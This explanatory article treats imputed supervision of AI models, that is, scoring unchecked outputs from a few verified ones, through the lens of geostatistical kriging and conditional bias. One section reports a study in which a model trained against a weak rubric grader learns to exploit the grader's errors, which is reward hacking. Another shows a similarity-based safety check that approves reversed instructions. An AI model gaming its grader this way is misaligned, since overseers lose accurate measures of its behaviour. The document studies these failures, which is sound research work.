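# Supervising AI with judgments interpolated from verified cases

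## What imputed supervision is and where it is used

Imputed supervision means training or scoring an AI model with verdicts on unchecked outputs, inferred from outputs that were checked. Suppose a language model writes 10,000 answers to medical questions, and the available doctors have time to check 500. Those 500 are verified cases, meaning that someone established directly whether each answer was right. In other settings, a test or a proof can do this. The remaining 9,500 answers still need scores, perhaps because a hospital wants to know how good the model is or because the model will learn from the scores. The developer infers the missing scores from the 500 verified cases, and each inferred score is an imputed judgment.

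Mining engineers faced this problem first. They measure the grade of ore at a few boreholes and have to estimate it for the rock in between. Geostatistics, the branch of statistics that grew out of this work in the 1950s, provides methods for making such estimates and calculating how wrong they are likely to be. In AI, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed the problem of limited checking under the name "scalable oversight". One framework it proposed was to train a model that sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts. According to the paper, an important part of this task is finding proxies that predict the reward and learning when they can be relied on.

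Imputed judgments are now ordinary practice. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), grading by a second language model, an "AI judge", has become the dominant way to evaluate language models, and such judges also supply rewards in training. The benchmark *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, is close to the medical example. Its developers had two experts and three candidate judges grade answers to 101 tasks against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Two of the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and the developers picked the cheaper one. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either take the judge's output as the truth or correct it by rule of thumb.

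### Why the truth is missing

Sometimes judging every case directly would take too much expert time or money. For *GDPval* (2025), a test built on real professional work, experts needed over an hour on average to make each comparison between competing submissions. Training needs far more judgments than testing does, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) is motivated by experts having too little time to supply them. A good AI judge can also be too expensive. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) put the price of grading 1,000 medical tasks at $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with the small open model Gemma 4 26B, and they reserved the expensive judges for evaluation.

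Delay is another obstacle, since nobody can score a forecast for next winter until then. Research mathematics has a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that the correctness of proofs for ten research-level problems was hard to establish without expert review, and few experts can review any given proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, while the rest had to wait for people to check them.

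Some checks are too dangerous to run. Anthropic used simulated people to test whether its model Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign of political or social influence, and it classed the result as inconclusive partly because the people were simulated. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the harder question of whether an advanced AI would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm. Nobody can safely test this by giving it the chance.

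The last obstacle is the checker's limited ability. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their examples include deciding how much we can learn about the next model from a set of experiments on today's models.

More money buys more doctors' hours, but it does little about next winter, and adding reviewers doesn't fix the errors on a task that reviewers systematically misjudge. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also separates the cost of human evaluation from the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. If cost is the only obstacle to verifying every case, the developer can draw the 500 at random from the 10,000, so that the verified cases are spread throughout the region of interest and the inference is interpolation. If the obstacle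 is danger or difficulty, the verified cases all come from the safe or easy side, and any verdict on the rest is extrapolation, an inference beyond the region that the verified cases cover.

Even a verified case is only as reliable as its checker. In *GDPval*, experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time. Both figures measure agreement with people who often disagree, so the five-point gap does not mean that the grader has a 5% error rate.

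### Embeddings, reward models and the training loop

To carry a verdict from one text to another, a program needs to measure how similar they are. It usually starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts having similar lists. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small public network that turns each text into 384 numbers. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space of 384 dimensions, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

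A reward model goes a step further and learns to score outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to do this at scale, with simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. A neural network then learned a score r for each clip, under the assumption that

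P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

A clip that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a clip that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices that people made, after which the network can score clips that nobody has watched. People judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues thought that having people supply the reward directly would be prohibitively expensive.

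Reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards. The policy, the AI model being trained, generates several answers to a question, and a scorer gives each one a reward. The algorithm then makes the well-rewarded answers more probable and the others less so, and the cycle repeats. In GRPO, the algorithm that Luo and colleagues use with eight answers per question, each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of the eight answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the scorer also gives one wrong answer a reward of 1, three answers get +1.29 each, and training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as each correct one.

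It matters whether a score is used to evaluate a model or to train it. In evaluation, the model doesn't change, and an error in the score misleads whoever reads it. In training, the error changes the model, which then produces new outputs for the same scorer to judge. Razin, Wang and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a scorer's accuracy on a standard benchmark may be misleading once the outputs of the model being trained differ much from those in the benchmark.

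### Filling the gap, and the assumption behind it

Developers have several ways to get from the 500 verdicts to the other 9,500:

- Copy the verdict of the nearest verified case, or the majority verdict of the nearest few.
- Link similar answers in a graph and let the verdicts spread along the links.
- Fit a reward model to the verified cases and have it score the rest. A common shortcut is to give a ready-made language model a rubric and use the verified cases only to choose or test it, as the makers of *PRBench* did. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose correctness no program can check.
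- Take a vote, either among several judges or among the model's own answers to the same question.
- Let an overseer, human or AI, extrapolate from tasks that people can check to tasks that they cannot.

These methods all depend on some version of the assumption that similar cases should get similar verdicts. The assumption is explicit in nearest-neighbour and graph methods. It is less visible in a reward model, where the features the network has learned determine which outputs count as similar. Voting doesn't use verified cases directly, so it depends on a looser assumption that agreement is as good a sign of correctness in unchecked cases as it was in checked ones.

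The assumption often holds. Two school arithmetic problems that differ only in names and numbers require the same method, and a model that solves one will usually solve the other. Luo and colleagues looked up the seven nearest neighbours of questions in mathematics and general knowledge and found that they shared a verdict about 80% of the time. That figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If 70% of all answers were right, two answers picked at random would share a verdict 58% of the time, so similarity would add only 22 points.

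It can also fail when a single word changes. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. One original began "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "withhold" to "administer" produced a rewrite that scored 0.96 against the original. A program that copied the verdict on the first instruction to the second would approve giving the drug to the patients who should not have it. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning that Frias tried. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

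This happens because reversing an instruction takes a word or two, while paraphrasing it replaces most of the words. A measure that mainly tracks wording therefore rates the reversal as closer to the original than the paraphrase. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) adds that the usual definition of similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. Answer grading has the same weakness. One component in a popular toolkit accepts an answer if it is similar enough to a reference answer, and in Frias's test it accepted between 43% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding. The test sets were small, and the two best embeddings did separate reversals from paraphrases fairly well when Frias held the amount of shared wording fixed. So the failure comes from particular embeddings and thresholds, and probably not from embeddings in general. Unlike a geologist,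 who works with fixed distances between boreholes, a developer chooses the distances by choosing an embedding, and has to find out whether verdicts change smoothly over them.

### Three questions about an imputed judgment

Whether imputed judgments are good enough depends on what they are used for. A patient wants to know whether the verdict on their own case is right, a hospital comparing models whether the average is right, and a developer whether training on the verdicts leads to good behaviour. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

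*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) shows that an AI grader can be good at ranking individual projects but poor at estimating their average mark, or the reverse. The study compared AI graders' marks for student projects, out of 100, with those of human teaching assistants. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to the assistants' ordering, with a correlation of 0.74, but marked 41 points too low on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of only 0.46. Its marks were typically off by 14 points, but because they erred in both directions, its average was only 6 points too low. Opus 5.5 is therefore better for judging which of two projects is stronger, while Haiku 4.5 gives a more accurate class average. With a few marks from a teaching assistant, Opus 5.5 would give the more accurate average too, because its error is nearly all a constant shift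 that could be estimated and added back.

Sheer numbers do not repair an average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works with a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its expected score is therefore

expected score = 0.9 × (true accuracy) + 0.3 × (1 − true accuracy).

If half of the 10,000 medical answers are right, the judge passes 4,500 of the right answers and 1,500 of the wrong ones, and reports an accuracy of 60%. It would still report 60% with a million answers. Two models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% score 78% and 72%, so a ten-point difference appears as six. At a true accuracy of 75%, the two kinds of error cancel and the reported accuracy is exactly right, but 15% of the individual verdicts are still wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are even more fragile,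 because a correction that suits one model's answers may not suit another's.

A model trained on a grader's judgments can learn to exploit the grader's errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Before training, this grader agreed with a panel of three stronger judges on 83% of rubric criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the model kept improving.

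Plesner and colleagues tested a dozen graders and found that a grader's agreement with a trusted reference helps to identify the very weak ones but does not reliably identify the best ones to train with. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement score, 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on Gemma's grades gave one of the strongest results, while training on Qwen's left the model worse than before it started. The experiments do not establish why. Razin and colleagues did prove that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow, if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy is likely to write. The same reward model may give one policy's outputs widely spread scores and another's nearly equal ones, so testing the scorer without the policy can miss the problem.

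## Estimating ore between boreholes and calculating the error

Mining is a simpler version of the problem because estimating the ore doesn't change the rock, whereas every score changes a policy in training. Mining therefore shows interpolation error on its own, without any optimisation against it.

### From Krige's mines to a general method

Danie Krige was a South African mining engineer who studied the gold and uranium mines of the Witwatersrand. According to USGS's *Kriging* (1996), he was struck by how unreliable estimates of ore reserves were, given the size of the decisions based on them. At the time, engineers estimated the grade of a panel, a block of rock they might mine, by averaging the samples from inside it and along its edges. Krige noticed that panels chosen for their high estimates turned out poorer on average than estimated, an error statisticians call conditional bias.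 In the early 1950s he proposed pulling each estimate towards the average of the whole deposit, and used regression to work out how far.

Around 1960 the French engineer Georges Matheron generalised the idea by giving each sample its own weight and choosing the weights that minimise the expected squared error. He named the method kriging, after Krige. Mines had no computers yet, so he grouped the samples until only two equations were left to solve. The meteorologist Lev Gandin independently developed almost the same method for weather maps.

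Cressie (1990), in *The origins of kriging*, equates kriging with optimal linear prediction in space, which makes it closely related to ordinary regression. Older mapping methods, such as weighting each sample by the inverse of its distance, also give a value at every point, but unlike kriging they provide no estimate of their error, as Burgess (2019) points out.

### The variogram

Kriging starts from a measurement of how quickly values become unlike each other as the distance between them grows. If Z(x) is the grade at place x, the variogram is

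γ(h) = ½ × average of [Z(x + h) − Z(x)]²

over all pairs of places a distance h apart. In practice an engineer sorts the pairs of samples into bands of distance, computes half the average squared difference in each band, and fits a smooth curve through the results.

The curve usually starts above zero, climbs and then levels off. Its value just above zero distance is the nugget, so called because a sample with a nugget of gold in it can come from right beside one with none. Measurement error adds to the nugget too. The plateau is the sill, which equals the variance of the values, and the range is the distance scale over which the curve approaches the plateau. Authors define the range in different ways, which matters when comparing their numbers. A common choice of curve is the exponential,

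γ(h) = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−h/a)),

where c₀ is the nugget and c₀ + c₁ the sill. This curve never quite reaches its plateau. At h = a it has made 63% of the climb, and at h = 3a it has made 95%. Some authors call a the range and others call 3a the range.

If verdicts are scored 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), the squared difference between two verdicts is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, so the variogram γ(h) is half the share of pairs at distance h that differ. Verdicts on the neighbouring questions that Luo and colleagues looked up differed about 20% of the time, so the variogram at that distance is about 0.10. If 70% of all answers were right, the verdicts on two randomly chosen answers would differ 42% of the time, and the sill would be 0.21. The nugget could then be anything from zero to about half the sill.

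A mine contains only one deposit, so nobody can repeat the experiment to measure the correlation between two particular places. Matheron dealt with this by assuming stationarity, which usually means that the mean is the same everywhere and that the covariance of two places (the average product of their departures from the mean) depends only on the distance between them. All pairs of samples 50 metres apart then count as repetitions of one experiment. The variogram becomes γ(h) = C(0) − C(h), where C(h) is the covariance at distance h, so an engineer who knows the variogram and the sill also knows the covariance. A weaker form of the assumption applies only to differences in value between places, and an extension called universal kriging lets the mean follow a trend.

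### Deriving the weights

The simplest version, simple kriging, takes the mean m as known. Its estimate at an unsampled place x₀ is

Z*(x₀) = m + Σᵢ λᵢ[Z(xᵢ) − m],

where the λᵢ are the weights. Let cᵢ be the covariance between sample i and the target, and Cᵢⱼ the covariance between samples i and j. Multiplying out the square gives the expected squared error of any set of weights:

C(0) − 2 Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢλⱼCᵢⱼ.

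Putting weight on samples that resemble the target makes the middle term larger and the error smaller. Putting it on samples that resemble one another makes the last term larger, because such samples partly repeat the same information. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero. This gives one linear equation per sample,

Σⱼ λⱼCᵢⱼ = cᵢ,

and putting the solution back into the expression for the error leaves the kriging variance:

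σ² = C(0) − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ.

Ordinary kriging, the usual choice in mining, doesn't need a known mean. It minimises the same error but requires the weights to add up to 1, so the unknown mean cancels out of the error. Its variance is larger because it also has to estimate the mean from the samples.

### Two verified points on a line

Suppose the mean is 0, the variance 1 and the covariance e^(−h), with verified points at positions 0 and 1. The covariance between the two points is e^(−1) = 0.368, and the covariance between either point and the place midway between them is e^(−0.5) = 0.607. By symmetry both points get the same weight λ, and the equation for each is

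λ(1 + 0.368) = 0.607,

so λ = 0.443. The kriging variance is 1 − 2 × 0.443 × 0.607 = 0.46. Someone who ignored the two points and guessed the mean would have an expected squared error of 1, so the two measurements remove a little over half of it.

| Position of the target | Weight on the point at 0 | Weight on the point at 1 | Simple kriging variance | Ordinary kriging variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
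| 0.5 (midway) | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 (0.5 beyond the end) | 0 | 0.607 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 3 (2 beyond the end) | 0 | 0.135 | 0.98 | 1.49 |

Even midway, the weights add up to 0.887 rather than 1, which pulls the estimate slightly towards the mean, much as Krige's correction did. If both points have the value 2, the estimate midway between them is 1.77. It falls to 1.21 half a unit beyond the end and to 0.27, close to the mean, two units beyond. At that distance the simple kriging variance is 0.98, which means the measurements are almost useless there. The ordinary kriging variance there is higher than the variance of the deposit, because two correlated points give a poor estimate of the mean.

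A third point close to one of the first two hardly helps. If we add one at position 1.1 and estimate the midpoint again, the new point gets a weight of exactly zero, because the point at 1 lies between it and the target. (The weight is exactly zero only for the exponential covariance without a nugget. With other covariances it is usually small.) A plain average of the three values would give the right-hand side two-thirds of the weight just because two of the points are there. Clusters are also a poor basis for estimating an overall average. Ten points with pairwise correlations of 0.9 determine it about as well as 1.1 independent points.

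Repeating a check helps more when each check is noisy. Suppose every measurement has an independent error of variance 1. One measurement half a unit from the target leaves a variance of 0.82. Ten measurements at the same spot reduce it to 0.67, and further measurements there can't reduce it below 0.63. Two measurements, one on each side of the target, reduce it to 0.69. Similarly, a developer whose doctors sometimes err may learn more by having a second doctor check a different answer than by having the first answer checked again, at least for imputing verdicts on the answers in between.

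### What the kriging variance leaves out

Once the variogram is fixed, the kriging weights and variance depend only on where the points are, not on the grades measured there. If the two points on the line had the values 3 and −3 instead of 2 and 2, the midpoint variance would still be 0.46, although most geologists would worry more about the estimate from 3 and −3. This is a defect for right-or-wrong verdicts. The variance of a single verdict is 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 in a region where 95% of answers are right, and 0.25 where half are right. Kriging with one variogram for both regions gives the same error in each if the verified cases are spaced alike.

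The reported variance is also accurate only if the variogram is. Suppose the true covariance is e^(−h), but the engineer estimates it from a small sample as e^(−h/5), with a range five times too long. At the midpoint, each weight rises from 0.443 to 0.498. The true expected squared error barely changes, from 0.46 to 0.47, but the engineer reports a variance of 0.10.

Two units beyond the end, the overlong range makes the estimate itself worse. The nearer point gets a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.135, and the farther one still gets none. The engineer reports a variance of 0.55, but the true expected squared error is 1.27, which is worse than ignoring the measurements and guessing the mean. With a range five times too short, the engineer overstates the error instead. At the midpoint, the reported variance is 0.99 and the true expected squared error is 0.82, and the estimate leaves most of the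 information from the two points unused.

An abrupt boundary breaks the stationarity assumption. If a thin sheet of different rock crosses the line at the midpoint, with a grade unrelated to the grades on either side, kriging still blends the two outer values and reports a variance of 0.46, but the true expected squared error is 1.54. If every borehole missed the sheet, no variogram computed from them would show it. Frias's reversed drug-trial instruction is the same kind of case. It needs the opposite verdict from the original, even though the cosine distance between them (1 minus the cosine similarity) is only 0.04.

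### Gaussian processes

Machine-learning researchers call kriging Gaussian process regression. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses it to estimate how often a model fails on a benchmark after grading only a few of its answers. The formulas for the estimate and its variance are the simple kriging equations, with the covariance renamed "kernel" and a noise variance added for each graded answer.

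The Gaussian process adds the assumption that the values jointly follow a normal distribution. Kriging gives the best linear estimate even without this assumption. If the assumption holds, no other estimate, linear or not, has a smaller expected squared error, and the kriging variance can be used to calculate a probability interval. At the midpoint of the line, the estimate plus or minus 1.33 then contains the true value 95% of the time. Scores of 0 and 1 are not normally distributed, but Huang and colleagues use the normal model because it allows exact calculation, and a version designed for binary scores often did worse in their tests.

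The variance doesn't depend on the values, so a developer can calculate before any grading how much each possible check would reduce the error. *ProEval* uses this calculation to pick the questions that reduce the error most.

The variance is easy to discard, however. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Machine Learning Predictions* (2026) fitted a Gaussian process to 54 human-labeled texts placed on a two-dimensional map, then used the estimates at 10,000 grid points as the human reward function in its experiments. That may be reasonable for a simulated test, but the experiments cannot reveal interpolation errors because they use the interpolated surface as the truth.

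### Looking for a variogram in language tasks

The equations can also work for points that aren't places in the ground, but they require differences in score to grow with distance in a regular way. Whether scores of language tasks do this in an embedding space has to be measured.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, fitted a variogram to such scores. The SAGE program improves a system prompt, the standing instructions for a language model, by proposing rewrites and keeping the better ones. They ran it and two simpler search programs on three tasks: turning descriptions of financial formulas into executable expressions (Formula), labelling entities in financial text (FiNER) and carrying out errands across several apps (AppWorld). They collected every prompt that had ranked among the top two at some stage of a search, embedded each as 3,072 numbers and used its accuracy on the training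 examples as its value. They then sorted pairs of prompts into 15 bands of cosine distance and fitted the exponential curve.

| Task | Prompts | Range a | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Prompts with similar embeddings tended to have similar accuracy, and on FiNER the similarity extended nearly four times as far as on the other two tasks. All three tasks used the same embedding, which suggests that a similarity threshold tuned on one task may be badly wrong for another. Thirteen of the FiNER prompts were too long for the embedding model and had been cut short, but leaving them out only changed the range to 0.64.

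Zhu and colleagues describe the range *a* as the distance at which accuracy becomes effectively uncorrelated, but on their curve the correlation at that distance is still 0.37. It falls to 0.05 at three times that distance, which for FiNER is 1.99. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so the distances between FiNER prompts almost certainly never reached the plateau, and the fitted range depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The correlations in the table also leave out the nugget, which Zhu and colleagues do not report. Without it, readers cannot tell how much of the variation between prompts could be predicted from a neighbour.

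The result is also limited because the points are not a random sample of possible instructions. They are prompts that a search found and kept, and many are rewrites of one another. They also form clusters with different average accuracies. Zhu and colleagues chose the variogram partly because it needs no overall mean, but differences between clusters still raise the curve at long distances. Most importantly, each value is an average over 90 to 1,000 training examples. Averaging removes much of the variation that matters when a developer wants a verdict on one answer, so these ranges do not show how far a single verdict can be extended to other answers.

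Evidence about individual questions comes mainly from work on routing, the choice of which language model should answer a given question. A router uses verified results on earlier questions to predict which models will do well on a new one. In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) computed something close to a variogram. For each pair of questions, Li measured how well many models' scores on one question correlated with their scores on the other, then grouped the pairs by embedding distance. Agreement fell as distance grew, and the correlation between the two was −0.815 on a set of science questions and −0.875 on school mathematics. If those figures describe the averages of the groups, as the procedure suggests, they show that agreement declined steadily but not that it declined by much, since averaging hides the scatter between individual pairs.

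Li also formally defines locality as requiring the difference between two scores to shrink to zero as the distance between their questions does. This rules out a nugget, and a reversed instruction with almost the same embedding as the original violates it. Li's practical advice is less strict, and includes treating a prediction with caution if the nearest verified questions are far away or disagree with one another. The kriging variance roughly measures that distance but doesn't account for the disagreement.

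Other results suggest that the nugget is large. In *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026), model scores on a question were about 65% similar to scores on its 20 nearest neighbours, against 58% for random questions. About 68% of the neighbours came from the same source as the question, against 18% at random, so neighbours were much more likely to share a question's type than its results. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that nearest-neighbour estimates ranked successful models above unsuccessful ones about as well as eleven trained routers did, and that all of these methods struggled to predict correctness on single questions. Either a large nugget or too few verified questions would explain this difficulty.

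There is a serious risk of having too few verified points, because an embedding has many more dimensions than a mine. Li estimated that the questions in one routing benchmark effectively occupy between 2 and 28 dimensions, depending on the data, although each embedding has 768 numbers. Halving the spacing between verified points takes four times as many points in two dimensions and about 270 million times as many in 28. In the higher-dimensional cases, few unchecked questions will have verified ones nearby on every side.

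Interpolation can fail when the verified data contains no cases from a question's own family of tasks. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on two benchmarks made up of several task families, over 95% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours belonged to its own family. When that family was removed from the verified data, about 80% of the neighbours came from a single other family, usually not the one whose results were most informative. Choosing a model by its results on these neighbours then did no better than always using the best single model. After subtracting a penalty for cost, the neighbour method averaged 0.6615 on one benchmark and 0.7529 on the other, compared with 0.6618 and 0.7575 for the single model. In Li's tests on unfamiliar datasets, nearest neighbours lost less accuracy than other routers, but this does not show that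 any of the routers beats a fixed choice.

Changing how the questions are represented can make the neighbours more useful. Torti and colleagues replaced the embedding with a language model's internal state as it processed the question, and the same nearest-neighbour rule's scores rose to 0.7007 and 0.7731. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025), a chemistry study, argues that for Gaussian processes too, general-purpose embeddings may not place substances with similar outcomes close together, and that adapting the embedding to the task can help.

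Huang and colleagues compared two sources of covariance, using right-or-wrong scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine datasets and grading 1% of the answers. With covariance from unmodified text embeddings, their estimate of the failure rate beat random sampling on only two datasets. A variant of this estimate that used no earlier results on the benchmark did so on six. With covariance calculated from other models' scores on the same questions, the estimate beat random sampling on all nine. Those scores serve as the repeated measurements that a mine cannot supply, so the method doesn't need to assume that similar texts get similar verdicts. It does need verified scores on the same questions from other models that fail in similar ways, and a developer facing new questions won't have those scores.

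## Mining the blocks with the best estimates

Estimates can be too high on average over the part of a deposit that a company mines, even if the errors average out to zero over the whole deposit. The company divides the deposit into blocks, estimates the grade of each one and processes only those above a cut-off, the grade at which the metal's value covers the cost of getting it out. Some blocks clear the cut-off only because their estimates are too high. Blocks rejected because their estimates are too low stay in the ground or go to the waste heap, so their errors don't offset the overestimates, and the processed ore turns out poorer than planned.

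For decades before Krige explained why, blocks with high estimates in South African gold mines had turned out poorer than expected and blocks with low estimates richer, according to Assibey-Bonsu (2015), in *In Memory of Professor Danie Krige*. A developer with 9,500 unchecked medical answers who keeps only the highest-scoring ones as training examples is making the same kind of selection as a miner who digs only the blocks with the best estimates.

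### The regression slope

Let Z be the true grade of a block and Z* its estimate. The estimate has a conditional bias if

E[Z | Z* = z] ≠ z,

which means that the blocks with an estimate of z do not have an average grade of z. To measure the bias, an engineer can plot true grades against estimates and fit the line a + bZ* with the smallest expected squared error, E[(Z − a − bZ*)²]. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = E[Z] − bE[Z*]. Putting this back leaves

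Var(Z) − 2b Cov(Z, Z*) + b² Var(Z*),

which is smallest when

b = Cov(Z, Z*) / Var(Z*).

If the estimates have the right overall mean and the slope b is 1, blocks estimated at one unit above the mean are one unit above it on average. If b is less than 1, high estimates are too high and low estimates are too low. The line gives the exact average of Z at each estimate when Z and Z* are jointly normal. For other distributions it is an approximation, which Deutsch, Szymanski and Deutsch consider reasonable in *Checks and measures of performance for kriging estimates*.

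Suppose an engineer gives each block the grade of its nearest sample, the samples vary as much as the blocks do, and the correlation between estimated and true grades is 0.6. The slope of the regression of true grades on estimates then equals the correlation, so blocks estimated at 2 standard deviations above the mean are on average 1.2 standard deviations above it. Real samples are much smaller than blocks and vary more, which makes the slope even lower.

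If the grades are normally distributed and the cut-off is one standard deviation above the mean, this method selects 15.9% of the blocks. Their average estimate is 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, but their true average grade is only 0.92 above it. That is below the cut-off, so the mine loses money on the average selected block even though the plan shows a profit on every one.

Nobody knows the true grades of unmined blocks, so engineers often test their method by cross-validation. They hide a sample, estimate its grade from the other samples and compare the estimate with the measured grade. Deutsch and colleagues also hide every other sample from the same drill-hole, since the blocks that need estimates rarely have a sample that close. A developer who tests imputed scores on held-out verified cases has the same reason to hold out near-copies of each case.

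### Why removing the bias flattens the map

Simple kriging with the right mean and covariance has a slope of exactly 1. This follows from the equations for the kriging weights,

Σⱼ λⱼCᵢⱼ = cᵢ.

The covariance between the true grade and the estimate is Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ. The variance of the estimate is Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢλⱼCᵢⱼ, which also equals Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ because Σⱼ λⱼCᵢⱼ = cᵢ. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so it is 1. Intuitively, this is because the kriging weights already minimize the squared error. If the slope b were anything but 1, an engineer could reduce that error further by multiplying every estimate's departure from the mean by b.

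The proof fails if the covariance is wrong. If the assumed range is five times too long, the estimate two units beyond the pair of verified points in the earlier example has a slope of 0.2. Ordinary kriging, whose weights must add to 1, generally has a slope below 1 even with the right covariance. For the same two points, the slope is 0.89 midway between them and 0.14 two units beyond them. A high estimate from ordinary kriging is therefore much less trustworthy in extrapolation than in interpolation.

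The price of a slope of 1 is a map smoother than the real deposit. The kriging variance is C(0) − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ, so the variance of the estimates is

Var(Z*) = C(0) − kriging variance.

The less informative the samples are about a block, the closer its estimate is to the mean. In the nearest-sample example, simple kriging multiplies each sample's difference from the mean by 0.6, which considerably changes the number of blocks estimated to be rich. The table gives grades in standard deviations above the mean, with the cut-off at 1.

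| Basis for selecting blocks | Share of blocks above the cut-off | Their average estimate | Their true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True grades, if someone knew them | 15.9% | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Grade of the nearest sample | 15.9% | 1.53 | 0.92 |
| Simple kriging from that sample | 4.8% | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Kriging correctly estimates the average grade of the blocks it selects, but counting rich blocks on the kriged map would find fewer than a third of those in the deposit. Copying the nearest sample gives the right number of rich blocks and the right average grade for them, but only 46% of the blocks it selects are truly above the cut-off.

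When samples are very sparse, even kriging gives almost no information about individual blocks. Armstrong and Champigny (1989) found in *A study on kriging small blocks* that the estimates for small blocks were uncorrelated with the true grades when the variogram range was less than half the sample spacing. They advised against using such estimates to calculate how much ore a mine can recover.

### The cost to a mine plan

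Magri and Couble (2003), in *The influence of conditional bias in optimum ultimate pit planning*, worked out how conditional bias affects the plan for a whole open-pit mine. They used drilling data from two real deposits, a carrot-shaped gold deposit in northern Greece and a copper deposit in northern Chile. For each deposit, they simulated a complete set of block grades consistent with the data and treated it as the truth. They then kriged the block grades from the drilling data in four ways, which varied in smoothness and conditional bias. Finally, they found the most profitable final pit for the simulated truth and for each set of estimates.

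In the worst case, conditional bias inflated net present value (future profits discounted to today) by 32% for the gold project and 5% for the copper project. The tonnage extracted was also 148% too high under the gold plan, compared with 1% under the copper plan. Magri and Couble attribute the difference to the shapes of the deposits. This may be because digging down to overestimated ore in a narrow, deep body requires removing a lot of the waste around it. Overestimates of rich blocks did more damage than underestimates of poor ones.

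The smooth estimates had little or no conditional bias, but they too led to pits that differed from the ideal ones, and they understated the project's value by 10% for gold and 6% for copper. The study covered only two deposits, with one simulated truth for each, so its results can't predict the errors at a typical mine. But they show that the same statistical fault can be nearly harmless in one mine and ruinous in another.

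### The dispute over single blocks and totals

Mining engineers agree about the arithmetic but disagree about what to do. McLennan and Deutsch describe two schools in *Conditional Bias of Geostatistical Simulation for Estimation of Recoverable Reserves*. Krige and his followers reject any block estimate they know to be wrong on average. They use many samples for each estimate and accept that the resulting map shows little variation. Assibey-Bonsu defends this rule with experience from the South African gold mines, where removing conditional bias accounts for about 70% of the improvement in block estimates achievable with today's most sophisticated methods.

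The opposing school wants its estimates to give the right amount of ore above the cut-off. Its members use few samples per estimate so that the estimates vary as much as the true grades do, and they accept the resulting conditional bias.

McLennan and Deutsch tried both approaches on a synthetic deposit, estimating blocks 10 metres across from samples 20 metres apart. The true block grades had a variance of 0.52. With at most 4 samples per estimate, the variance of the estimates was about right, at 0.55, but the slope was only 0.53. With up to 24 samples, the slope rose to 0.88 and the variance fell to 0.20.

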